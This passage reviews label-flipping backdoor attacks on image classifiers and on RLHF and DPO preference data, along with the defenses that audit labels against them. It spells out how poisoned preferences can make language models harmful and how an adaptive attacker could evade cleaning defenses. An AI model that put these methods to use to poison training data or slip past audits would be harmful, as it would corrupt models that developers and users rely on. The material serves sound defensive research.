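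FLIP does worse when the attacker knows less. With 1,500 flips, its success rate fell to 74.1% when the attacker had seen only 40% of the training images, and to 21.8% when the attacker had seen only 20%. Flips planned on one network worked 98.0% of the time on a somewhat larger one, but 40.2% of the time when the developer started from a large pretrained network and trained only its last layer. With a trigger of three altered pixels, the attack succeeded only 29.9% of the time.

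Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, also found that FLIP was highly sensitive to the choice of network and failed on several other data sets. Their own label-only attack uses variation already present in the images, such as background color, as its trigger. On CIFAR-10, relabeling 225 images (0.5% of those outside the target class) gave the attack a 97.9% success rate and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A defender who deleted 3,000 images to stop that attack would discard at least 2,775 correctly labeled ones, so results on 1,500 flips may not carry over.

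### Two scores and four feature spaces

Dey and Islam tested label audits against FLIP. In each audit, the defender scores every training image, deletes the most suspicious ones and trains a new network on the rest. The defender has no trusted set and doesn't know which classes the attacker chose. Every network was a ResNet-32, a small image classifier, and every attack flipped 1,500 labels and used the wave-pattern trigger.

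Their neighbor-disagreement score is the share of an image's nearest neighbors that have a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{\text{number of neighbors whose label differs from that of image } i}{k},$$

where *k* is how many neighbors the defender compares. With *k* at 20, an image that has 15 neighbors with other labels scores 0.75. This is the same comparison as in Deep k-NN, turned into a score instead of a yes-or-no vote.

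The prototype score compares an image with whole classes. A class's prototype, $\mu_c$, is the average of the features of every image with that label, scaled to length 1. The score is

$$p(i) = \max_c \, f_i \cdot \mu_c - f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde y_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the image's own features, also scaled to length 1, $\tilde y_i$ is its label in the training set, and the dot product measures similarity. If an image labeled "cat" has a similarity of 0.55 to the dog prototype and 0.40 to the cat prototype, it scores 0.15. An image that is closest to its own label's prototype scores 0, which was true of about 92% of the training images.

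A prototype is harder to corrupt than a neighborhood vote. If an attacker flips 200 labels in a region of 250 similar images, the flipped labels win nearly every vote there, but those 200 images barely move an average over 5,000. FLIP's 1,499 flips to "cat" are a bigger problem for the prototype, since they make up about 23% of the images with that label. Dey and Islam therefore also tried a trimmed prototype, computed by dropping the 20% of images in each class furthest from a first average and averaging the rest.

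They calculated the scores in four feature spaces:

- **Poisoned features** come from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels.
- **Clean-label features** come from the same layer of the same kind of network, trained on the correct labels. A defender with correct labels wouldn't need an audit, so this is only a control.
- **Small and large DINOv2 features** come from two sizes of a public image network that learned from photographs without labels. Dey and Islam kept these networks frozen, meaning that they did no further training on CIFAR-10.

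### Changing only the feature space

For dogs flipped to "cat", the neighbor score had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned features, barely better than guessing. The same score on the same labels reached 0.967 with the small DINOv2 features and 0.995 with the clean-label features.

Dey and Islam also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision measured at each flipped label, going down the ranking from the most suspicious image. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here, because 3% of the labels are wrong.

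| Features | Neighbor score, truck to deer | Neighbor score, dog to cat | Trimmed prototype, truck to deer | Trimmed prototype, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Small DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Large DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Clean-label | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The poisoned features do badly because training on the flipped labels moves each flipped dog toward the images labeled "cat", until most of its neighbors are labeled "cat" too. Jha, Hayase and Oh had also seen this in a plot, where the flipped images merged with the target class during training. Frozen features can't shift this way because the network that produces them is never trained on the flipped labels.

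The clean-label control rules out another explanation, that a small network trained with labels produces poor features for label audits. The control is generous, though, because its network had trained on the correct label of every image it later helped to check, so its features already reflected those labels.

In Dey and Islam's results, good features seem to be necessary for the audit scores to work, but once a defender has them, the choice of score matters about as much. For dogs flipped to "cat", moving the neighbor score from poisoned to small DINOv2 features raised average precision from 0.05 to 0.35. Switching to the trimmed prototype in the same DINOv2 features raised it by more, from 0.35 to 0.73. Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space determines the outcome and the score does not, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

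The poisoned features also contain information that the neighbor score misses. Activation clustering splits the images that share a label into two clusters and treats one as suspect, without comparing any image with its label. Among the images labeled "cat", it had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned features and only 0.122 on DINOv2 features. The flipped dogs apparently formed their own cluster within the "cat" class. That would also explain why the neighbor score failed, since each flipped dog would be surrounded by others with the same wrong label.

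### Equal deletions, different models

To compare the detectors fairly, Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each one, 2,981 for the truck attack and 2,728 for the dog attack, and then retrained the network. All the detectors used the small DINOv2 features, including confident learning, which got its predicted probabilities by cross-validation.

| Detector | Attack success, truck to deer | Attack success, dog to cat | AUROC, dog to cat | Average precision, dog to cat |
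|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 99.7% | 94.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Neighbor score | 8.6% | 53.6% | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| Neighbor score using degrees of similarity | 11.4% | 56.9% | 0.971 | 0.42 |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% | 0.959 | 0.35 |
| Prototype score | 0.4% | 23.0% | 0.951 | 0.67 |
| Trimmed prototype score | 0.2% | 25.7% | 0.951 | 0.73 |

The trimmed prototype removed the truck backdoor completely, since the remaining 0.2% is about how often a network trained on correct labels makes the same mistake. It also restored most of the lost accuracy. Over three training runs, accuracy after the truck attack averaged 92.2% with this defense, compared with 92.6% for a network trained only on correct labels.

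On the dog attack, choosing a detector by AUROC would lead a defender to a less effective one. Confident learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype score (0.959 versus 0.951), but the backdoor worked 2.6 times as often after confident learning. Both neighbor scores had even higher AUROCs, yet the attack success rate after using them was more than twice the rate after using either prototype score.

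Two made-up rankings of 1,500 flips and 48,500 clean images show how this can happen. The first detector ranks 2,000 clean images at the top, then all the flips, then the remaining clean images. Each flip outranks 96% of the clean images, so AUROC is 0.959, but deleting the top 2,000 images removes none of the flips. The second detector ranks 1,350 flips at the top and scatters the other 150 at random among the clean images. Its AUROC is slightly lower, at 0.95, but deleting the top 2,000 images removes 90% of the flips. Their average precision differs much more, at about 0.25 for the first detector and 0.91 for the second.

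Average precision isn't a reliable guide either. Using degrees of similarity raised the neighbor score's average precision on both attacks, but both retrained networks were slightly worse. Trimming the prototype had the same two effects on the dog attack. These differences may be chance, since they are only about three points and repeated runs of the trimmed prototype on that attack had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The gap between confident learning and the prototype scores is far too large to be chance.

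The number of flips that remain after deletion explains more. At these budgets, the neighbor score caught 91.3% of the flips in the truck attack, leaving about 130. FLIP with 150 flips succeeded 12.4% of the time in the original experiments, close to the 8.6% here. In the dog attack, the neighbor score caught 67.7% of the flips and left about 485, enough for a working backdoor. Because the success rate climbs quickly between 150 and 500 flips, missing a few hundred more can make the attack succeed far more often.

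### SPECTRE and the clean images it deletes

Before this study, the strongest published defense against FLIP was one that searches the poisoned features. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, designed it for conventional backdoors:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, take each image's features *h* from a hidden layer, and keep only the main directions in which they vary.
2. Estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean images, using a method that tolerates a small share of poisoned ones.
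3. Rescale the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu).$$

4. Score each image by its distance from the center, giving more weight to directions in which the rescaled images still vary unusually.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The rescaling, known as whitening, brings out small but consistent differences. Suppose clean images vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, and poisoned images are shifted by 5 units in the second direction. A method that uses only the direction with the most variation will miss the poisoned images. After whitening, the shift is five times the normal variation.

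In one of the original tests, 250 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger gave an attack success rate of 89.0%. SPECTRE reduced the rate to 0.1%, while spectral signatures, an earlier defense that uses the direction of greatest variation without whitening, left it at 88.0%. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* reports that FLIP's success rate with 1,500 flipped labels was 1.7% after SPECTRE, 79.4% after spectral signatures and 86.3% after activation clustering. The paper recommends SPECTRE to developers.

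Dey and Islam obtained almost the same result on the truck attack, 1.0%, but they had to delete 20% of every class, or 10,000 images. On the dog attack, the same deletion left the backdoor working 51.3% of the time, compared with an average of 24.3% for the trimmed prototype after 2,728 deletions. They then measured how many clean images each method destroys on the way to catching 90% of the flips:

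| Method | Clean images destroyed, truck to deer | Clean images destroyed, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototype, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
| Highest loss under the poisoned network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

The loss filter is a one-time version of small-loss selection. It needs no second network, but by the end of training the poisoned network has fitted many of the flipped labels, so the losses of flipped and clean images overlap.

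The gap between 69 and 8,555 exaggerates the difference in practice. SPECTRE's deletions went up in coarse steps, so it had caught 96% of the flips by then. More importantly, only someone who knows which labels are wrong can stop at exactly 90%. When Dey and Islam retrained their networks, they set the number of deletions to the number of images with a neighbor score above 0.5, which a defender could compute. That gave 2,981 deletions in the truck attack. At least 1,481 of them were clean images, because there were only 1,500 flips.

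A better stopping rule might save many of those images. Otsu's method picks the threshold that best divides a set of scores into two groups, without needing any correct labels. Applied to the untrimmed prototype score, it flagged 1,405 images in the truck attack and caught 88.3% of the flips, so only about 80 of the flagged images were clean. In the dog attack, it flagged 1,630 images and caught 70.8% of the flips. A trusted set of 1,000 images would help more there. With a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%, the same score caught 92.2% of the flips but flagged 3,607 images. Dey and Islam didn't retrain a network after any of these cuts.

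They also tested SPECTRE with a defender who knows the target class, an assumption that its designers tried to avoid. SPECTRE scores each class separately, and most of the 8,555 images it wrongly deleted without this knowledge came from classes that the attacker had hardly touched. Knowing the target class lets the defender restrict all deletions to it. In the dog attack, SPECTRE then caught 82.8% of the flips and deleted 1,739 clean images, which is roughly as good as the trimmed prototype.

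Hayase and colleagues included a step that identifies the target class from the scores, although Dey and Islam say no defender has this knowledge. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, the step chose correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%. All those attacks altered images, so the step may be less reliable when only the labels are wrong. If it works on FLIP, SPECTRE requires far less from a defender than 8,555 clean images.

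The DINOv2 approach takes less computing time in either case. Running the small DINOv2 network over the training set took about 8% as long as training the ResNet-32 once. SPECTRE requires a full training run before it can score anything and another afterward.

### An attacker who knows the score

The tests so far used flips chosen without regard to any defense. Dey and Islam also tested their adaptive attacker, which uses the defender's own DINOv2 features and scoring code to keep every flip's score below a limit. Flips affect one another's scores, so the attacker recalculated the scores with the chosen flips in place and selected again, three times in all.

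When the attacker in the dog attack tried to evade the prototype score, that score caught only 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbor score caught 58.5%. This comparison favors the neighbor score because the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. But the neighbor score was also much harder to evade. At the same limit, the attacker could make 579 flips under the prototype score and only 5 under the neighbor score.

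The difference makes sense for flips that are spread out. A dog relabeled as a cat only has to be nearly as similar to the average cat as to the average dog to pass the prototype score, but it needs real cats or other flipped dogs near it to pass the neighbor score. With 20 neighbors, the neighbor score can also take only 21 values, so the attacker has few small adjustments to make.

From this, Dey and Islam conclude that the detector with the best results against an ordinary attack is the first to fail against an adaptive one. The retrained networks complicate that conclusion. In a further test, the defender deleted 5% of the data using either score, against an attacker who aimed at either score. The first row below repeats the results for the attacker who ignored both, with slightly more images deleted:

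| What the attacker tried to avoid | Attack success after the neighbor score | Attack success after the prototype score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.6% | 25.7% |
| The neighbor score | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| The prototype score | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Avoiding detection made the backdoor much less effective. Deleting images lowered success by only four or five points in the adaptive tests, so the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time even without cleaning, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who did not try to hide. After cleaning, an attacker would have had far more success against the neighbor score by not hiding, while hiding made almost no difference against the prototype score.

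The prototype score still gives more protection if we compare the worst result in each column, about 26% against 54%. An attacker might do more damage with a looser limit that hides some flips and lets the audit catch others, so neither figure is a guaranteed upper bound.

Switching scores after the attacker had adapted didn't help either. Against flips chosen to evade the prototype score, the neighbor score caught 45.0% and the prototype score 28.4%, but attack success on the retrained networks differed by only two points, which is within the variation between runs. Dey and Islam take this as evidence that catching more flips eventually stops reducing attack success. The hidden flips may instead have contributed little to the backdoor, so catching more of them mattered less.

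This attacker could also have been stronger, because it didn't rerun FLIP's optimization with the limit built in. An attacker that did would look for flips that are both inconspicuous and effective, and might lose much less of the backdoor. Dey and Islam don't claim that their audit would work against it.

### Counting the flips that would pass unnoticed

Dey and Islam tried to predict which pairs of classes leave room for a hidden attack. For each pair, they counted the images of one class that would pass the neighbor score if an attacker relabeled them as the other. At a threshold of 0.5, a dog relabeled as a cat would pass if at least ten of its 20 nearest neighbors were cats. The calculation uses DINOv2 features and correct labels, and doesn't require an attack or a training run.

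These are the counts for the four pairs they attacked, with the average success over three training runs when the attacker ignored the defense and the defender used the trimmed prototype:

| Attack | Images that would pass | Average precision | Success without cleaning | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.98 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
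| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.73 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection became less precise as the count rose, but attack success after cleaning was practically the same for counts of 72, 82 and 265. At most, the count therefore separates pairs with no room for an attack from pairs with some. Among pairs with some room, it does not predict how bad the attack will be.

Even that rests on one pair. Of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of them, truck to deer. Trucks and deer look nothing alike, while the other three attacks involve similar classes, so almost any measure of similarity would have made the same prediction. The truck flips also came from the original FLIP release, whereas Dey and Islam generated the other three sets themselves. Attacking a few more of the 29 pairs would test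 the prediction directly.

There is better evidence that the attacker cannot hide the flips for trucks and deer. When the attacker had to keep every flip's neighbor score at or below 0.9, a very loose limit, the attack's success rate without cleaning fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. Only eight trucks could meet that limit.

For the other pairs, the count understates the attacker's options because it is based on one flip at a time. A dog with eight cats among its 20 neighbors wouldn't pass alone, but it would if the attacker also flipped two of the neighboring dogs. Those two don't need to pass alone either if other flips surround them. A large enough group of flips could therefore pass even when the count is zero, as in the earlier case of 200 flips among 250 similar examples.

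The count also doesn't much help a defender who suspects an attack, because calculating it requires the correct labels. Dey and Islam present it as a tool for researchers and haven't checked whether the result is the same when calculated from flipped labels.

### One data set and a familiar kind of image

All these results come from CIFAR-10, one network design, one flip budget and one trigger. Dey and Islam tried a second trigger, a small black-and-white patch, but the undefended attack worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original FLIP experiments. They had put the patch in one corner of the image instead of all four, so they drew no conclusions from that test. They tested only deletion, and suggest trying relabeling or down-weighting next.

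The choice of data set matters most for the frozen features. DINOv2 never saw CIFAR-10's labels, but it learned from web photographs, which include many dogs, cats and trucks. A plain nearest-neighbor classifier using its features is 96.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, about four points better than the ResNet-32 that the audit was protecting. Both scores depend on images of the same class being close together in DINOv2's features, which might not be true of medical scans or satellite images. A defender could train a network on the scans themselves without labels, as *SEI-SHIELD* did with radio signals, but nobody appears to have tested such features against FLIP.

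## Cleaning flipped preference labels in reward-model training

Developers of language models also train on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to a prompt a person judged better, instead of naming a class. Developers use many of these labeled pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

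A label-flipping attacker swaps the winner and loser in a preference pair without changing the text of either answer. Each pair has only one possible wrong label, so the attacker only chooses which pairs to flip, and the defender relabels a pair by reversing its label.

### What one flip does to the loss

Let *d* be the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and the rejected answer. The usual model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, turns this gap into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer, $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The loss and its gradient are

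$$\ell = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \nabla \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla d.$$

Flipping the label replaces *d* with −*d* in the loss, which gives

$$\nabla \ell^{\text{flip}} = \sigma(d)\,\nabla d, \qquad \nabla \ell^{\text{flip}} - \nabla \ell = \nabla d.$$

Suppose the model has learned a gap of 2, so σ(*d*) is 0.88. A correct label pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.12, and a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88, so one flip cancels about seven correct labels on similar pairs. The two pushes balance when the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of correct to flipped labels, which is 2.2 if 10% of labels are flipped, 0.8 if 30% are and zero if half are.

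Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by dividing the language model's current probability of writing it by the probability before DPO training began, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant β. Much of the research on flipped preferences uses DPO because it is simpler to run.

### Attacks with flipped preferences

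Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested DPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), using 42,537 pairs from a public data set about harmless answers. They first trained a model on the clean data, then attacked the pairs where it most strongly preferred the chosen answer. In their main attack, they swapped the labels and added a trigger to the end of the prompt, which is more than a label flipper can do. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5:

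| Pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, about 212 chosen pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. Without the trigger, the attack was far weaker. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by score gap, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, so an attacker who controls only labels would need to flip a very large share of them to make a model harmful in general. The attacker also needs to know which model the developer will train, because the most useful pairs for attacking Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models.

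In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data in eight scenarios. They found that the attack's effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, and that larger models were not always more resistant.

Later attacks are more targeted. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and swaps some or all of their labels, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies how to produce the attacker's preferred result with the fewest flips.

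*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In such a model, ∇*d* depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, so the attacker can calculate each flip's effect on the gradient before training starts. The attack works like this:

1. Choose the parameters that the trained model should end up with.
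2. Calculate the total gradient of the clean data at those parameters. Training would settle there only if this total were zero.
3. Add flips one at a time, each time choosing a pair whose effect lines up best with what remains to be canceled.

### A vote of ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public data set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models tended to prefer the rejected answer in those pairs even after training on the label.

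To check these scores, they had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest. They also split the training data into tenths by gap and trained a separate reward model on each. The two tenths with the lowest gaps produced models worse than guessing, and reversing the labels in those tenths made the models much better.

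Whether reversal improved training on the full data set depends on which labels are right. Models trained without reversal scored higher on the original validation labels, but models trained with it did better overall when Wang and colleagues included GPT-4's labels in the comparison. They conclude that the models trained without reversal had fitted the annotators' mistakes.

The vote is not fully independent of the labels, because all ten models train on the labels they later judge, without the cross-validation that confident learning uses. The method also reverses far more labels than most attackers could flip, so most of the reversed labels would be ones the attacker never touched, as with the examples that co-teaching drops. Some of those will have been annotators' mistakes, but others will have been correct.

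### Reversing or removing doubtful pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One is close to the vote of ten, with eight reward models trained on the data set itself. Another uses a committee of six public reward models and flags a pair if more than half of them prefer the rejected answer. After cleaning, they trained a Llama 3 model with DPO and had a separate reward model score its answers:

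| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Own reward models, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own reward models, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Public committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Public committee, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing doubtful pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels, and reversal often left the model worse than no cleaning at all. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs that the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so swapping the winner doesn't help.

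An attacker who flips labels in the developer's data can't change the public committee's models, because they were trained elsewhere. The table may slightly overstate the committee's lead, though, because the model that scored the answers is also a reward model and may favor the same kinds of answers. Yeh and Li also had no correct labels to compare with, so they couldn't measure recall or how many correct labels were flagged.

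### Influence functions and biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them themselves. Using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, they imitated one careless annotator who always prefers the longer answer, which flipped 6.56% of labels, and another who leans toward the more flattering answer, which flipped 4.17%. They then estimated each training pair's influence on a trusted set. Compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 made this practical for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

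| | Length bias | Flattery bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUROC, reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped pairs flagged when recall is 80% | 34% | 51% |

Influence was clearly the best of the scores compared, but it would be a poor basis for automatic cleaning. Catching 80% of the length-biased flips means flagging about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 unflipped ones, a precision of 14%. For flattery, precision is about 6%.

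The defender also knew roughly what to look for. The trusted set for length bias contained only pairs in which the shorter answer had won. When Min and colleagues replaced it with pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUROC fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. A trusted set from a different data set gave 0.620. The size of the trusted set mattered much less, and about 50 pairs were enough.

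They also tried reversing the most suspicious labels. In the flattery experiment, reversing 6.26% of all labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on 171 pairs in which the less flattering answer was preferred, but lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on 150 pairs in which the more flattering answer was preferred. The 171 pairs were also the trusted set used to choose which labels to reverse, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting those particular pairs.

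The length results are harder to interpret because even the reward model trained on the original labels did no better than chance. It was right on 58.5% of the pairs won by the shorter answer and 41.8% of those won by the longer one, an average of 49% when weighted by group size.

### When honest people disagree

Min and colleagues then applied the length-bias detector to the original data, with no added flips, and asked people to judge the 100 most suspicious pairs without seeing the labels. The judges disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs a tie. Reversing all 100 labels would have corrected 47 and introduced errors in 38. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the judges disagreed with 13 labels and called 18 pairs a tie.

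Labelers often disagree about which response is better. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. If every labeler had the same independent chance of picking the more popular answer, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 16% of labels went to the less popular one. If an attacker then flipped 1% of the labels, there would be about 16 honest minority labels for every flipped one, and the two kinds would look the same. By contrast, an audit of CIFAR-10's test images confirmed errors in about 0.5% of the labels.

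A careful person can usually check the label on a photograph. A small dog may look like a cat, but a closer look or a better photograph would show that it is a dog. Preferences are subjective, and as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, there is no gold standard to compare them with. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, a label favoring the detailed answer is a hard example, but checking cannot show it to be right or wrong.

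A reward model needs minority labels to learn how strong a preference is. When labels split 60 to 40, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(60/40), or 0.41, which correctly represents a mild preference. If a defense removes or reverses the 40, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the model learns to treat a mild preference as a near certainty. If an attacker flips 20 of the 60, the split becomes 40 to 60, the same split an honest group with the opposite preference would produce.

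Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also tried on doubtful pairs, is gentler than reversing the labels. It treats each label as mostly one preference and partly the other. If the smaller part is 10%, the training loss is lowest when the reward scores of the two responses differ by 2.2, even when all the labels agree.

### Removing pairs without judging their labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the *K* pairs whose flips could change the gradient most, where *K* is the largest number of flips the defender expects. The defender doesn't have to decide which labels are wrong. The defense ranks pairs by β times the length of the difference between the two answers' features. Swapping the answers doesn't change that length, so flips can't affect the ranking.

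They tested it on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers with 30% of the labels flipped, using a simple model on fixed features. The results show how far each trained model's choices ended up from those of a model trained on clean labels, measured by KL divergence (lower is better):

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effect | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
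| Removal | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Loss corrected for 30% random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Removal did best in the middle column because the attacker and the defender used the same ranking, so the defense deleted every flipped pair and nothing else. It deleted only 42% of the targeted flips, which came from the gradient-canceling attack, and removal alone did worse against them than no defense. The loss designed for random noise was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones.

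When fewer labels are flipped, the defense can do more harm than the attack. In another test on 6,000 pairs from each of three data sets, with 5% of labels flipped, removal with the penalty left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far any *K* flips can move the gradient, even if the attacker knows the defense. With *N* pairs, scores $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ and δ as the highest score among the pairs that remain, the explicit limit is

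$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}\Big) + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Without any defense, the same reasoning gives a limit of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$, which is never larger than the limit with removal. So the explicit guarantee, though valid, doesn't show that removal helps. A tighter version that uses the actual change in the clean gradient after removal might show this.

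### What an informed attacker could flip

As of late 2026, no published work appears to have tested any of these cleaning methods against an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues and Yeh and Li studied errors already in the data sets, Min and colleagues flipped labels by fixed rules, and Yang and colleagues used attacks that were not tailored to the defense.

An attacker who knew about the ten-model vote could flip most of the labels on one topic. All ten models would then learn the wrong preference on that topic, and the vote would reverse the labels that were still correct. If the defense instead removed pairs ranked above a cutoff score, the attacker could calculate the same ranking and flip only pairs below the cutoff, so the defense would delete none of the flips.

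The public committee is harder to evade because the attacker can't change its models. But the attacker can download them and find pairs where the committee's choice differs from the human label. Flipping one of those labels makes it match the committee's choice, so the flipped label passes the check. This limits the attacker to reinforcing preferences the committee shares, but these could include favoring long or flattering answers.

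Attackers can also hide flips in pairs whose answers have nearly equal scores, where a flipped label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Such answers can still differ greatly in length, tone or political slant, so the effects add up if the attacker always flips toward the same trait. The flattery flips in the experiment by Min and colleagues were partly of this kind, because they were limited to pairs whose flattery ratings differed by less than 1.5 points on a five-point scale. They were harder to detect than the length-biased flips, even with a trusted set designed to expose them.

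## What is lost when correct but hard examples are removed

A detector can catch most flipped labels and still delete more correct examples than wrong ones. Suppose an attacker flips 3% of 50,000 labels, and a detector flags 90% of the flipped labels and 5% of the correct ones. Deleting everything it flags removes 1,350 of the 1,500 flipped examples and 2,425 correct ones. If the attacker flips only 0.5% of the labels, using the same detector removes 225 flipped examples and about 2,490 correct ones.

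With a flip budget *f*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *a*, precision is

$$\frac{rf}{rf + a(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a detector screens 50,000 training examples, catches 90% of the flipped labels, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. If everything flagged is deleted, 36% of the deleted examples were actually flipped when the attacker flips 3% of the labels, and only 8% when the attacker flips 0.5%. With no attacker, the detector would still delete 2,500 correct examples. For half of the deletions to be flipped examples at the 0.5% budget, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%. The same problem occurs in practice. About half of the images that Dey and Islam deleted in the truck attack were clean, and co-teaching drops mostly correct labels when its drop rate is far above the flip rate.

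The damage to the model depends on which clean examples the defense deletes. Deleting a random 5% would barely change most models, but the clean examples that a detector wrongly flags are mostly hard ones, and some may be the only examples of their kind in the training set.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to keep unusual examples. The theory treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common and a great many are rare, which gives the distribution a "long tail". The argument then runs as follows:

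1. In a training set of *n* examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.
2. Some of these are so rare that the model will almost never meet another member, so learning the label gains nothing. Others make up about 1/*n* of the data, so learning the label should help with future inputs.
3. A single example doesn't reveal which kind of subpopulation it came from.
4. The model therefore does best by memorizing the labels of all these lone examples, useless ones included.

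To put a price on ignoring them, let α be the frequency of a subpopulation. The average frequency of those that appear exactly once is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

A learning method's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1$ for every lone example whose label it fails to fit.

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is 0.47/*n*. A model that fit none of these examples would have about 8 percentage points more error, or 7 if there were ten classes and it guessed a tenth of them correctly. This is a large increase over the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%.

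The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much false alarms could lower accuracy. If all 2,425 wrongly deleted examples were the only ones of their kind, deleting them would lower accuracy by about two points. FLIP lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about three points, so a careless defense could lower it nearly as much as that attack did.

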